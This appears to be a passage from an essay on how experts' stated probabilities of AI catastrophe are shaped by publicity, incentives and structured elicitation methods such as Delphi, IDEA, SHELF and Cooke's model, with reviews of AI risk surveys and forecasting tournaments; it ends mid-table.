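In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to sort the words in the transcripts into topics. They compared newer members with experienced ones because they reasoned that newer members had more of a reputation still to make. After the change, newer members came better prepared, covering more topics and citing more figures when they discussed the state of the economy. When the committee discussed what to do, they joined in less and stayed closer to Greenspan's topics. Newer members also gained influence,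 measured by whose topics other members later took up. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity.

Influence over a conversation is an indirect measure of its quality, and the study does not show that interest rate decisions improved. The result still suggests that publicity affects some parts of an answer differently from others. If AI experts react the same way, publishing their names would lead them to give better-researched reasons and more conventional probabilities.

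### Feynman and the shuttle engineers

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, recalled in *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* questioning three NASA engineers and their manager, Judson Lovingood. He asked each of them to write on a piece of paper the probability that an engine failure would prevent the shuttle from completing a flight.

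Two of the engineers' answers worked out at about 1 in 200 and the other was 1 in 300. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify the risk, and listed what NASA based its judgement on, such as past experience and quality control. When Feynman pressed him for a number, Lovingood first said that success was 100% certain, then subtracted a tiny amount, which he put at 1 in 100,000. All three engineers' estimates were over 300 times higher.

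In his appendix to the commission's report, Feynman described a similar division over the chance of losing the whole vehicle. Engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and management at 1 in 100,000. The shuttle flew 135 times, and two flights ended in disaster. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million. Neither accident began in the main engines, so this record is not a direct test of the numbers on the slips.

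Feynman's story is better evidence that people with different jobs give different estimates than that an audience changes them. It doesn't show that writing in private made the engineers honest, because Feynman never asked them for a spoken answer to compare with the written one, and their names were no secret. The slips did prevent the engineers from hearing their manager first. Lovingood's figure also came from an official NASA document, so he may well have believed it.

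Still, Lovingood's first answer has a recent parallel. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta about AI safety. *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the staff could not put a number on the worst-case risk. Evan Hubinger had publicly given one a month earlier. The staff may have had no estimate, in which case refusing to invent one was honest. But refusing is also the safest reply for a company's representative, and Lovingood gave a number when Feynman insisted.

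### Do scientists avoid drama?

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* that climate scientists tend to understate. They reasoned that scientists value restraint and scepticism, and lose more credibility when a dramatic claim proves wrong than when a cautious one does. In one of the paper's examples, satellites measured sea level rising by about 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006, while the central projection of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had been below 2 mm. The IPCC's 2007 report then left possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of its main projections because scientists could not yet model them well.

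If AI researchers have the same habits, their public estimates will be too low. This argument has several problems. A projection that turns out too low may still have been the scientists' sincere best guess, and leaving out a process that nobody can model is reasonable even if it makes the total too small. Climate scientists have also overstated change. The same 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The IPCC's 1990 report projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade, more than occurred over the next two decades, partly because greenhouse gases increased more slowly than its scenario assumed.

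Unlike climate scientists, AI experts publish no joint assessment in which many colleagues and governments must agree on every sentence, and some of the most prominent experts get attention by being dramatic. Academics whose colleagues regard talk of extinction as unscientific seem most likely to be reticent.

### Do AI insiders understate the risk in public?

The argument that people draw from Jacob Coxon's claim, that insiders sound calmer in the press than in private, has three steps:

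1. Insiders are more worried than their public statements suggest.
2. They hold back because speaking plainly would cost them something.
3. Listeners should therefore adjust insiders' public estimates upwards.

The evidence that experts are more worried in private than in public is mostly testimony. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, and Axios reported that dozens of people inside AI companies had sounded increasingly frightened over months of conversations. Neither gave private probabilities to compare with public ones.

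Former employees have stated higher figures. At the New York hearing, Coxon said that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI on the current path. Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reports that Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". But losing control is a broader outcome than extinction, which Hubinger put at ">10%", a figure with no upper limit. People who resign over safety were also probably more worried than their colleagues to begin with. Showing that leaving a company frees people to say more would require estimates from the same person before and after they left.

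There is better evidence that speaking can have drawbacks for experts. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk freely about the risks. According to Fortune (2024), Miles Brundage, who led a policy team at OpenAI, left in October 2024 and wrote that the company had placed increasingly tight limits on what he could publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) in August 2024 of a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of advanced AI, and of growing influence from the company's communications and lobbying staff. Both accounts concern restrictions on publishing, though. Brundage gave his when he announced his departure, and Kokotajlo gave his after he had left.

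In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). OpenAI called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this. Balesni wrote that they had lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. Korbak said the company's stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said talking to METR was his job.

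ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three also feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Neither their account nor OpenAI's involves a punishment for stating a probability. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, employees who are unsure what the company will treat as sensitive may say less. If the researchers are right, speaking is riskier still. In both cases, the effect on anyone's p(doom) is a guess.

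However, Hubinger and Marks posted their warnings while working at Anthropic, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to slow automated AI development, as Nolan reports, though signing with a thousand others is less risky than speaking alone. Izaguirre (2026) reports in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that within days of Coxon's posts, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all publicly agreed that AI development needed to slow down. They may have changed their minds, or Coxon may have made it easier to say what they already thought. The second explanation would support the claim that experts had been understating their concern, but would also suggest that they now understate it less.

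The final step, correcting the stated number, is the weakest. Even someone convinced that insiders understate the risk doesn't know by how much. People can soften their words, saying "serious risk" instead of "terrifying", without changing their number, and doubling that number would then make it less accurate.

### Do they overstate it to promote their companies?

Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same posts. Their argument also has three steps:

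1. Frightening estimates benefit AI companies, by making their products seem powerful or by encouraging regulation that keeps out smaller rivals.
2. The people who state these estimates share in the benefit.
3. They therefore state higher estimates than they believe.

The companies plausibly benefit, but this is uncertain. When Hubinger posted, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Yet The Next Web reports that David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, responded by calling for a pause in the sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Companies selling shares must also disclose serious risks to investors, so a company may mention catastrophe to protect itself from lawsuits rather than to advertise.

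Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" the valuation. He may still have other motives, since he has become a prominent campaigner for regulation and presumably benefits from attention. Current employees such as Hubinger may well own shares, so they could still gain from a higher valuation.

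Even if AI company employees have a motive to give high estimates, that doesn't prove the motive influenced them. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely to join an AI company, so its employees could give high estimates and own valuable shares without one causing the other. Machine learning researchers gave similar estimates in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, where no company's publicity depended on any one respondent. Promotion therefore isn't needed to explain a publicly stated estimate of about 10%, though we can't tell from the survey what Hubinger would have answered in it.

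Some harsh critics of the companies also reject the commercial explanation. Newport thinks AI companies could stop building their most dangerous systems with almost no effect on expected revenue, and suspects they continue because of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence. If he is right, insiders' estimates are sincere but mistaken, and it would be better to examine their arguments than to correct for salesmanship.

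One of Brundage's reasons for leaving was that people often dismiss warnings from industry as hype. An employee who expects this reaction may keep quiet, or may state a lower number so that it sounds less like advertising.

### Who has reason to say what

The table lists the likely motives of different speakers, assuming each wants to keep the approval of the audience they depend on. The directions are predicted from these motives, not measured.

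| Speaker | Reasons to go higher | Reasons to go lower | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Seeming to have powerful technology; support for rules that suit large companies; warning investors | Reassuring customers and regulators; not appearing reckless | Unclear; vague phrases or a moderate figure |
| Lab researchers | Respect from worried colleagues; drawing attention to safety work | Fear for their jobs; limits on what they may publish; accusations of hype | Lower in official settings, possibly higher among colleagues |
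| Academics | Media attention; funding for research on AI risk | Reputation among sceptical colleagues; the habit of restraint | Lower in most departments |
| Campaigners | Urgency; donations; standing out | Credibility with officials | Higher |
| Sceptics | Not wanting to appear complacent | A reputation for debunking hype; opposition to regulation | Lower |

A motive to give a low estimate is not evidence that the estimate is wrong. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of the industry, is known for scepticism, but he may be right. He regards cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks but knows of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone. A campaigner who says 90% may likewise have a motive to go high and still be right. Each group also attracts people who already hold its views, so campaigners would give higher estimates than sceptics even if nobody adjusted their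 answers for an audience.

No published study appears to have compared the probabilities that the same AI experts give in private and in public. The nearest case is Hinton's pair of figures, but he stated both publicly. A direct test could recruit experts who have not yet published an estimate, ask them all the same question, and randomly tell half of them that their answers will appear under their names. Lower numbers from the named group would show caution in front of an audience, while higher numbers would give some evidence to critics who suspect exaggeration.

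## The Delphi method and other structured panels

An anonymous survey shields experts from an audience, but it also stops them learning from one another. The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s, is meant to let them learn without the pressures of a meeting. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describe it as a series of questionnaires "interspersed with controlled opinion feedback".

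According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first Delphi panel asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000. After several rounds of questionnaires, the range was 167 to 360, so the highest answer had gone from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest. Nobody has ever learned the true number, so we can't tell whether the estimates also became more accurate as they converged.

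In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) lists three features of the procedure. Members answer anonymously, which weakens the influence of dominant people. They answer in rounds, and between rounds a facilitator sends everyone a summary of the group's answers, which keeps out irrelevant discussion. The group's final answer is a statistic, usually the median, so members don't need to give in if they still disagree at the end, and their answers count equally.

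### Five experts, two rounds

Suppose the same five experts, who privately put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%, join a Delphi panel. Each gets the same written question and returns a sealed estimate with a few lines of reasons, so none of them speaks first. The facilitator tells everyone that the median is 5% and that the middle half of the answers lies between 2% and 10%. The facilitator then invites the experts at 1% and 30%, who fall outside that range, to defend or reconsider their answers, a step that *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes. Their reasons go to the whole panel without their names.

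Suppose that in round two everyone moves halfway to the median in log-odds.

| | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 5.2% |
| Round two | 2.3% | 3.2% | 5% | 7.1% | 13.1% | 5.1% |

The second round has halved the range in log-odds, but the median is unchanged and the average has hardly moved, so the panel looks more united without having changed its answer. The median can change only if somebody crosses it. The average can also change if people on one side move further than people on the other, and it improves if the least accurate people move most.

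### Is the extra work worth it?

Dalkey tested whether this happens, mostly with students from the University of California, Los Angeles. They answered questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Between the first and second rounds, the group's median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51 and did not move on 80. People who kept their first answer had tended to be more accurate than people who changed theirs. The same pattern helped Becker and colleagues' decentralised groups.

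In a direct comparison with face-to-face discussion, the questionnaire groups were closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion groups on 7. Dalkey acknowledges that this could easily be chance. He also describes an experiment by Campbell that used real forecasts of 16 economic indices. Compared with groups that could work however they liked, Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 indices and less accurate on 2. When Campbell then brought the Delphi groups together to discuss a few of the indices, most of the forecasts they discussed got worse.

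Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted the results of the studies published up to then:

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining individual estimates without feedback | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 | 1 | 2 |

If Delphi made no difference, a split of 12 studies to 2 or better would turn up less than 1% of the time, and a split of 5 to 1 or better about 11% of the time, so the advantage over discussion is less certain. Counting studies this way gives a tiny study as much weight as a large one and doesn't measure the size of the gain. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. They warn that laboratory versions of Delphi differ from the original idea, for example in how expert the panellists are and what feedback they get, and they think a properly run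 panel might do better.

### The pull of the median

RAND also published the method's harshest critic, Sackman (1974), who argued in *Delphi Assessment* that governments and companies should stop using conventional Delphi until somebody had validated it. One of his main complaints was that the consensus came from "manipulated group suggestion". Showing panellists the median in effect tells them the "correct" answer, and they know the final report will present the median as the best estimate. Sackman compared them with Sherif's participants in the dark room, who converged within about as many sessions as a Delphi panel has rounds.

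Sackman's evidence includes an experiment that McGregor published in 1938. People predicted how many members the US Communist Party would have the next year after seeing either no figures, the true figures for past years, or figures five times too high.

| Figures shown | Middle half of the predictions | Top of that range divided by the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10 |
| True | 33,000 to 38,000 | 1.15 |
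| Five times too high | 160,000 to 180,000 | 1.13 |

The people shown false figures had no reason to doubt them, and they agreed with one another as closely as the people shown true ones. Anyone who judged the three groups by how closely their members agreed would have trusted the misled group as much as the informed one.

Unlike McGregor's false figures, a Delphi median reflects what the panellists know. In Dalkey's data, how far people moved depended strongly on their distance from the median and weakly, but noticeably, on their distance from the truth. There was some learning, but the answers drew together more than their improvement in accuracy justified, and Dalkey concluded that there had been "too much convergence". As one remedy, Dalkey proposed telling panellists only where they stood in the group, for example higher than 80% of the others, so that they would have no exact figure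 to aim at.

Sackman's general verdict went too far. He based it on the method's principles and on examples, and Rowe and Wright's later count went against it, at least for questions with known answers. The criticism of the median has held up better. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* found substantial social influence even in a variant of Delphi where people saw only a summary of the group's answers. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned* warns that panellists in later rounds may lean on early results instead of assessing the evidence afresh, and that a visible majority can suppress legitimate dissent even when its members are anonymous.

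Anonymity deals with several of the pressures described so far. A junior researcher cannot defer to the most famous person on the panel without knowing which answer is theirs, and nobody can mock a colleague for an unsigned estimate. But panellists usually know who else was invited. *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* cites a suggestion that people move further towards a summary they find credible. If so, the median of ten celebrated scientists will influence panellists more than the median of ten strangers, and some of the influence of status will return through the panel's collective reputation. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, point out that panellists may also treat a confident tone as a sign of status when it is a poor guide to expertise.

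Even when panellists are anonymous, the procedure can put some pressure on them to conform. If only outliers have to defend their answers, panellists can avoid that work by moving inside the range. Sackman noticed that holding out can also mean another tedious round for everyone, which gives even stubborn people a reason to yield. Anonymous panellists may also put in little effort, as Croushore warned about economic forecasters. Sackman timed himself as a Delphi panellist and answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each.

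### Numbers or reasons

*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* notes that feedback can consist of individual estimates, a summary statistic or arguments. An expert who said 1% can learn from a median of 5% that most of the panel is more worried, but not why, or whether the others all relied on the same report. If the feedback includes reasons, the expert can discount arguments they have already considered and revise their estimate only for those that are new to them.

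In Dalkey's experiments, sharing reasons did not make answers more accurate. One group wrote down reasons for its outlying answers and saw them in the next round, while a control group saw only statistics. However, the participants were students guessing quantities such as the number of telephones in Africa. They had few useful reasons to share, so this was a weak test of whether sharing reasons helps experts.

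In an experiment that Gene Rowe and George Wright published in 1996, people who received reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who received only statistics, but the changes they made tended to be for the better. Bolger and Wright likewise recommend collecting detailed reasoning from panellists and feeding it back to the panel. They add that people usually give other people's opinions too little weight. This complicates the worry about conformity, because a panel can move too far towards its median and still not move far enough towards its best-informed member.

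Sharing written reasons can also bias a panel's estimates. A facilitator who shortens the reasons affects which arguments sound convincing. A vivid story about how a catastrophe could happen is also easier to write than a list of the many ways it might not, so written reasons might raise estimates whether or not the reasons are right. No study mentioned here tests this for catastrophes.

### The IDEA protocol

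IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies it to risks from AI and describes it as a modified Delphi process. Panellists first study the question and privately record an estimate. They then see one another's answers, normally under code names, and discuss the differences. The discussion is meant to share evidence and expose misunderstandings of the question, and panellists don't have to agree. Each panellist then privately gives a second estimate, and the facilitator averages the second estimates.

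The protocol is meant to reduce the first speaker's influence and public compliance. Everyone makes an estimate before the discussion starts, and someone who agreed with the group aloud can still write down a different estimate afterwards. It does less to limit the influence of persuasive or senior people, since panellists in a live discussion can recognise a voice even when the speaker has a code name.

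For quantities, IDEA asks four questions in a fixed order:

1. What is the lowest the value could realistically be?
2. What is the highest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the extremes first prevents experts from anchoring them on their best guess. The fourth answer, the expert's confidence in the range, lets the facilitator convert everyone's range to the same confidence level. Suppose an epidemiologist expects 500 cases of a disease next year, with a range of 200 to 1,000 and 60% confidence. To get a 90% range, the facilitator stretches each side by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower limit becomes 500 − 1.5 × 300 = 50 and the upper limit becomes 500 + 1.5 × 500 = 1,250.

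The fourth question makes less sense for the probability of a single event, and users of the protocol usually drop it in that case. A count of disease cases can eventually be checked against the estimated range, but no observation can show that the chance of a catastrophe was between 2% and 10%.

Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four questions in 2010 with epidemiologists and ecologists. Ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time contained it 68% of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but less so than in earlier studies that used other formats. In 2018, Victoria Hemming and colleagues reported a test of the whole protocol, in which 76 people in eight groups predicted 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' pooled estimates nearly always beat those of individuals, and they improved further when people discussed their estimates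 and then made a second one. The advantage of pooling mostly shows the value of averaging, which needs no protocol. The improvement after discussion is better evidence for IDEA, although we cannot tell from one case study how much of it came from the discussion rather than from having time to think again.

### The Sheffield framework

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, ends with a single view that the whole group agrees on. The experts read a shared summary of the evidence, then each privately writes down a plausible range, a median and the points that divide the range into equally likely quarters. The facilitator turns each expert's answers into a probability curve and shows the curves side by side, and the experts discuss why they differ.

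In the last step of SHELF, the group describes what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. This observer has no reputation or earlier statements to defend, so an expert who has said 30% in public for years can accept, without taking back the 30%, that the observer would give some weight to a colleague's estimate of 1%. Sealed first estimates may strengthen experts' urge to defend their positions, and this step addresses that urge. It also moves the group from independent impressions to a shared all-things-considered estimate.

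The Sheffield method protects less than Delphi against the influence of status and the desire for approval, because the experts negotiate the final answer aloud and under their own names. They are asked to agree on what an impartial observer would believe, and a dominant member can present their own opinion as the observer's. The method relies on a skilled facilitator to notice this.

There is little evidence on SHELF's accuracy, and no large collection of its results checked against known answers appears to exist. People often use it to estimate things like a drug's likely effect before a trial, where each panel produces one agreed curve, so there is little to score. Rowe and Wright found no consistent winner among structured methods, which gives no reason to think SHELF does worse than Delphi but is only weak support for using it.

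### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, dealt with status in another way. His classical model weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows or will soon know the true answers. The experts usually answer separately, so they don't hear each other's answers. A famous expert who does badly on the test may have no influence on the result.

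For each question an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth should fall below 5% of the time, a median, and a high value that the truth should exceed 5% of the time. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these shares pᵢ, and the shares the expert actually achieves on N questions sᵢ. The analyst computes

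2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and looks up how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance (using the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). That probability is the expert's calibration score.

Suppose that over 20 questions, the truth falls into one expert's four intervals 2, 8, 7 and 3 times. Five answers lie outside the expert's range instead of the expected two, but chance could explain the difference, and the calibration score is 0.27. For a second expert, the truth falls into each interval five times, so half the answers lie outside the range and the score is 0.00014, nearly 2,000 times lower. The model multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how narrow, and therefore informative, the expert's ranges are. It can also give zero weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff.

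Abigail Colson and Cooke checked the model in 2017 on 33 studies by setting the weights with some of the test questions and scoring the results on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and informativeness. The performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative but somewhat less well calibrated on the held-out questions, so whether they were better depends on how much one values each quality. In *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), Cooke adds that simple averages can be unreliable because experts' percentage errors have very fat tails. A few answers are wrong by enormous factors, and adding more experts may not stabilize the average.

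Test questions can miss distortion caused by an audience. An expert has every reason to be accurate on a question with a known answer, but may still adjust an estimate of the probability of catastrophe if it will become public. The test score would then give extra weight to a distorted estimate.

### From test questions to an unprecedented event

All this evidence comes from questions with checkable answers, on subjects such as telephones, reef measurements and economic indices. Nobody can score a panel's answers about AI catastrophe, so judging them by the panel's record on ordinary questions assumes that the skill carries over.

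The best argument for the assumption is that the tests measure habits of judgement as well as knowledge of a field. Someone whose "90%" ranges miss half the time on familiar questions is unlikely to become careful on harder ones. These differences between experts seem to be real. In 2021, Cooke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the answers of 530 experts within their panels and found that luck could not explain the gaps in performance.

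In *Scalable Delphi*, which used language models as the panellists, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) make a more modest version of the argument, one that applies to any quantity that nobody can observe. They ask whether an estimator fails tests that every reliable one must pass, such as being accurate on similar questions with known answers and responding sensibly to new evidence. An estimator that passes may still be wrong, but there is good reason to ignore the estimates of one that fails.

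The strongest objection to testing experts on questions with known answers is that the probabilities of interest are too small for a short test to check. Suppose one expert gives each of 20 unrelated rare events a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. The chance that none of the events happens is 82% if the first expert is right and 98% if the second is, so seeing none happen barely favours the second expert. It would take hundreds of such events to separate the two. A test of 20 questions can expose an expert whose ranges are far too narrow, but it cannot show whether anyone can tell 1% from 0.1%, and much of the disagreement about catastrophe is over differences of that kind.

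A panel may also have no real knowledge to refine. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) uses "ignorance" for cases in which people do not know the relevant outcomes or mechanisms, and argues that neither a probability nor a plausible range then means much. Dalkey (1969) similarly found it hard to say how useful it was to give a decision-maker "refined speculation". People who think they understand how a catastrophe would come about will reject that description, so the panel would also disagree about whether its estimates are speculation.

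On balance, test questions are a reasonable way to identify experts who overstate their certainty, but a poor basis for choosing between small probabilities.

### When a panel's range halves

When a panel's range narrows by half between rounds, as in the example with five experts, a facilitator may be right to report growing consensus, but the two sets of answers alone are rarely enough to tell.

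The median offers a first clue. In the example, everyone drifted towards 5% and the median did not move. Suppose instead that the expert at 30% had described a finding the others did not know, and that after some argument everyone moved halfway to 15%. The answers would be 4.1%, 5.7%, 8.8%, 12.3% and 21.6%. The range has halved as before, but the median has risen to 8.8%, and the displayed figure of 5% cannot have caused that rise. This is not conclusive, because a persuasive but false argument would have the same effect, and experts whose evidence balances out at 5% would learn from one another without shifting the median.

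Knowing which experts changed their estimates helps to explain the change. If a particular finding caused it, experts who had already read that finding should have kept their estimates, and the others should be able to say what they learned. Their explanations need checking against the reasons that circulated, because people can be influenced without noticing, as most of Sherif's participants were. The panellists' ranges also matter, because if five best guesses have converged but each expert still thinks anything from 0.5% to 20% is plausible, the experts are no more certain than before.

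A more direct test is to mix in questions whose answers are known. If the panellists move towards the median as readily when it is wrong as when it is right, their convergence on the catastrophe question deserves little trust.

In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) had 252 people make ten yes-or-no forecasts, then showed them answers and reasons collected earlier from other people. They chose these so that two thirds always contradicted the participant, whether the participant was right or wrong. People who scored higher on open-mindedness were more likely to change their answer, but people who had been less confident were not. This gives some reason to doubt that well-informed panellists will hold firm because they are confident, though the participants were members of the public making short-term forecasts.

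A real panel could run a version of this without misleading anyone. The facilitator would randomly split the experts into two halves, show each half only its own median, and give both the same written reasons. By chance, the medians might start at 3% and 8%. If each half converges on its own starting median, the median is influencing the answers. If the halves move towards each other, the reasons are the more likely cause, since neither half has seen the other's number. A third group that answers twice with no feedback would show how much people change their answers just from having time to think. This takes more experts than most panels have, and with five or six in each half the result would be noisy.

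A facilitator who has only the numbers from the two rounds should publish both sets. The second-round median may well be the better estimate, given Delphi's record on questions whose answers people could check. The first-round range is the safer guide to how far the experts disagree, because they gave those answers before seeing one another's.

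## What surveys and panels on AI risk have found

Several research groups have used surveys and structured panels to ask experts how likely an AI catastrophe is. Typical answers range from about one in a thousand to one in four, depending largely on who answers and what counts as a catastrophe. In some of these studies, participants spent weeks or months reading one another's estimates and arguments. Those studies come closest to showing whether such exchanges make the estimates of experts who disagree about AI converge.

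### Anonymous surveys of AI researchers

The largest of the surveys is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which 2,778 AI researchers answered in October 2023. Almost all its questions repeated those of the group's 2022 survey. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

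The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. Respondents could not see one another's answers, so the survey itself did not push them toward agreement. However, the 2022 survey had also produced a median of 5%, and some respondents who had read about it may have repeated that figure.

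The survey also asked the question in other ways. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the 2023 respondents saw at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as extinction. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives medians of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. In the 2022 edition, the higher median came from the version that mentioned humans losing control of advanced AI. That version should get the lower answer, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could end humanity, but mentioning it presumably brings a particular story to mind. A few words in the question can therefore double the median without any social influence.

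People who answer a survey may also be more worried than those who ignore it. Suppose researchers who would say 5% or more are twice as likely to reply as those who would say less. If half of the replies are at 5% or more, only a third of all researchers hold that view, and the median for the whole field is below 5%. The bias could run the other way if people who think the risk is nonsense are keener to reply.

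The Harvard audience suggests that this kind of selection can have a large effect. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from the AI Impacts survey and asked it before the talk, so the talk could not have influenced the answers. The average was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. They attribute the difference partly to who chose to come, along with changes to the question and two more years of AI progress.

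Newer figures are hard to find. AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked an online forum for recent surveys of this kind. Katja Grace, lead author of the AI Impacts survey, replied in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon, but Kauk was still using the 2023 answers for comparison in November 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development. This opinion about policy cannot be converted into a probability, because a researcher who puts catastrophe at 1% might still want to slow down, and one who puts it at 20% might think that slowing down would make things worse.

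### The persuasion tournament

Unlike the survey respondents, who never met, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (June to October 2022) had many opportunities to influence one another. Specialists and superforecasters first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams, and later worked in mixed teams. The organisers offered money for persuading others.

| Median estimate, by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
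|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

A catastrophe here meant the death of about a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people. The specialists and superforecasters were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, where the specialists' median estimate was eight times the superforecasters'. Karger and colleagues conclude that four months of discussion did not materially move either group, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

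People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore not be specific to AI. Some people may think the world is more fragile than others do, or may write "3%" where others write "0.3%" to express a similar degree of worry.

Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of movement in forecasts would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but makes more sense if they were looking for support for what they already believed, which is easier when no result will prove them wrong. As evidence, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This is weak evidence, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and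 alarming ones for 2100.

The tournament participants most worried about AI also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. Someone who believes that most informed people put the risk at 10% will see their own estimate of 15% as moderate and feel little pressure to lower it. The worried participants may have formed this impression among friends and colleagues who shared their views. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI risk is common in that movement.

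Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every kind of catastrophe. A simpler explanation than greater accuracy is that their own views were more typical. If everyone assumes that others think roughly as they do, people with typical views will predict others' forecasts best, whether or not those views are right. In this tournament, a participant who put the chance of AI extinction at 20% was far from typical.

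Forecasters with good records on short-range questions don't always give low estimates of AI risk. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. A reader commenting on the tournament's announcement pointed out that Samotsvety was among a handful of forecasters who had stood out in another contest, and that several of these forecasters were more worried than the average superforecaster. The reader acknowledged that this was a tiny sample.

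Some participants were unhappy with the conditions for debate. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten most of their reasoning. Their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another said they had never had a good exchange of this kind in a comment thread and had wanted calls instead. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may differ from those who left, and it isn't clear whether that raised or lowered the medians.

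### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

A follow-up in April and May 2023 dealt with several of these complaints. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to work out why, over eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, referred by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

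| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
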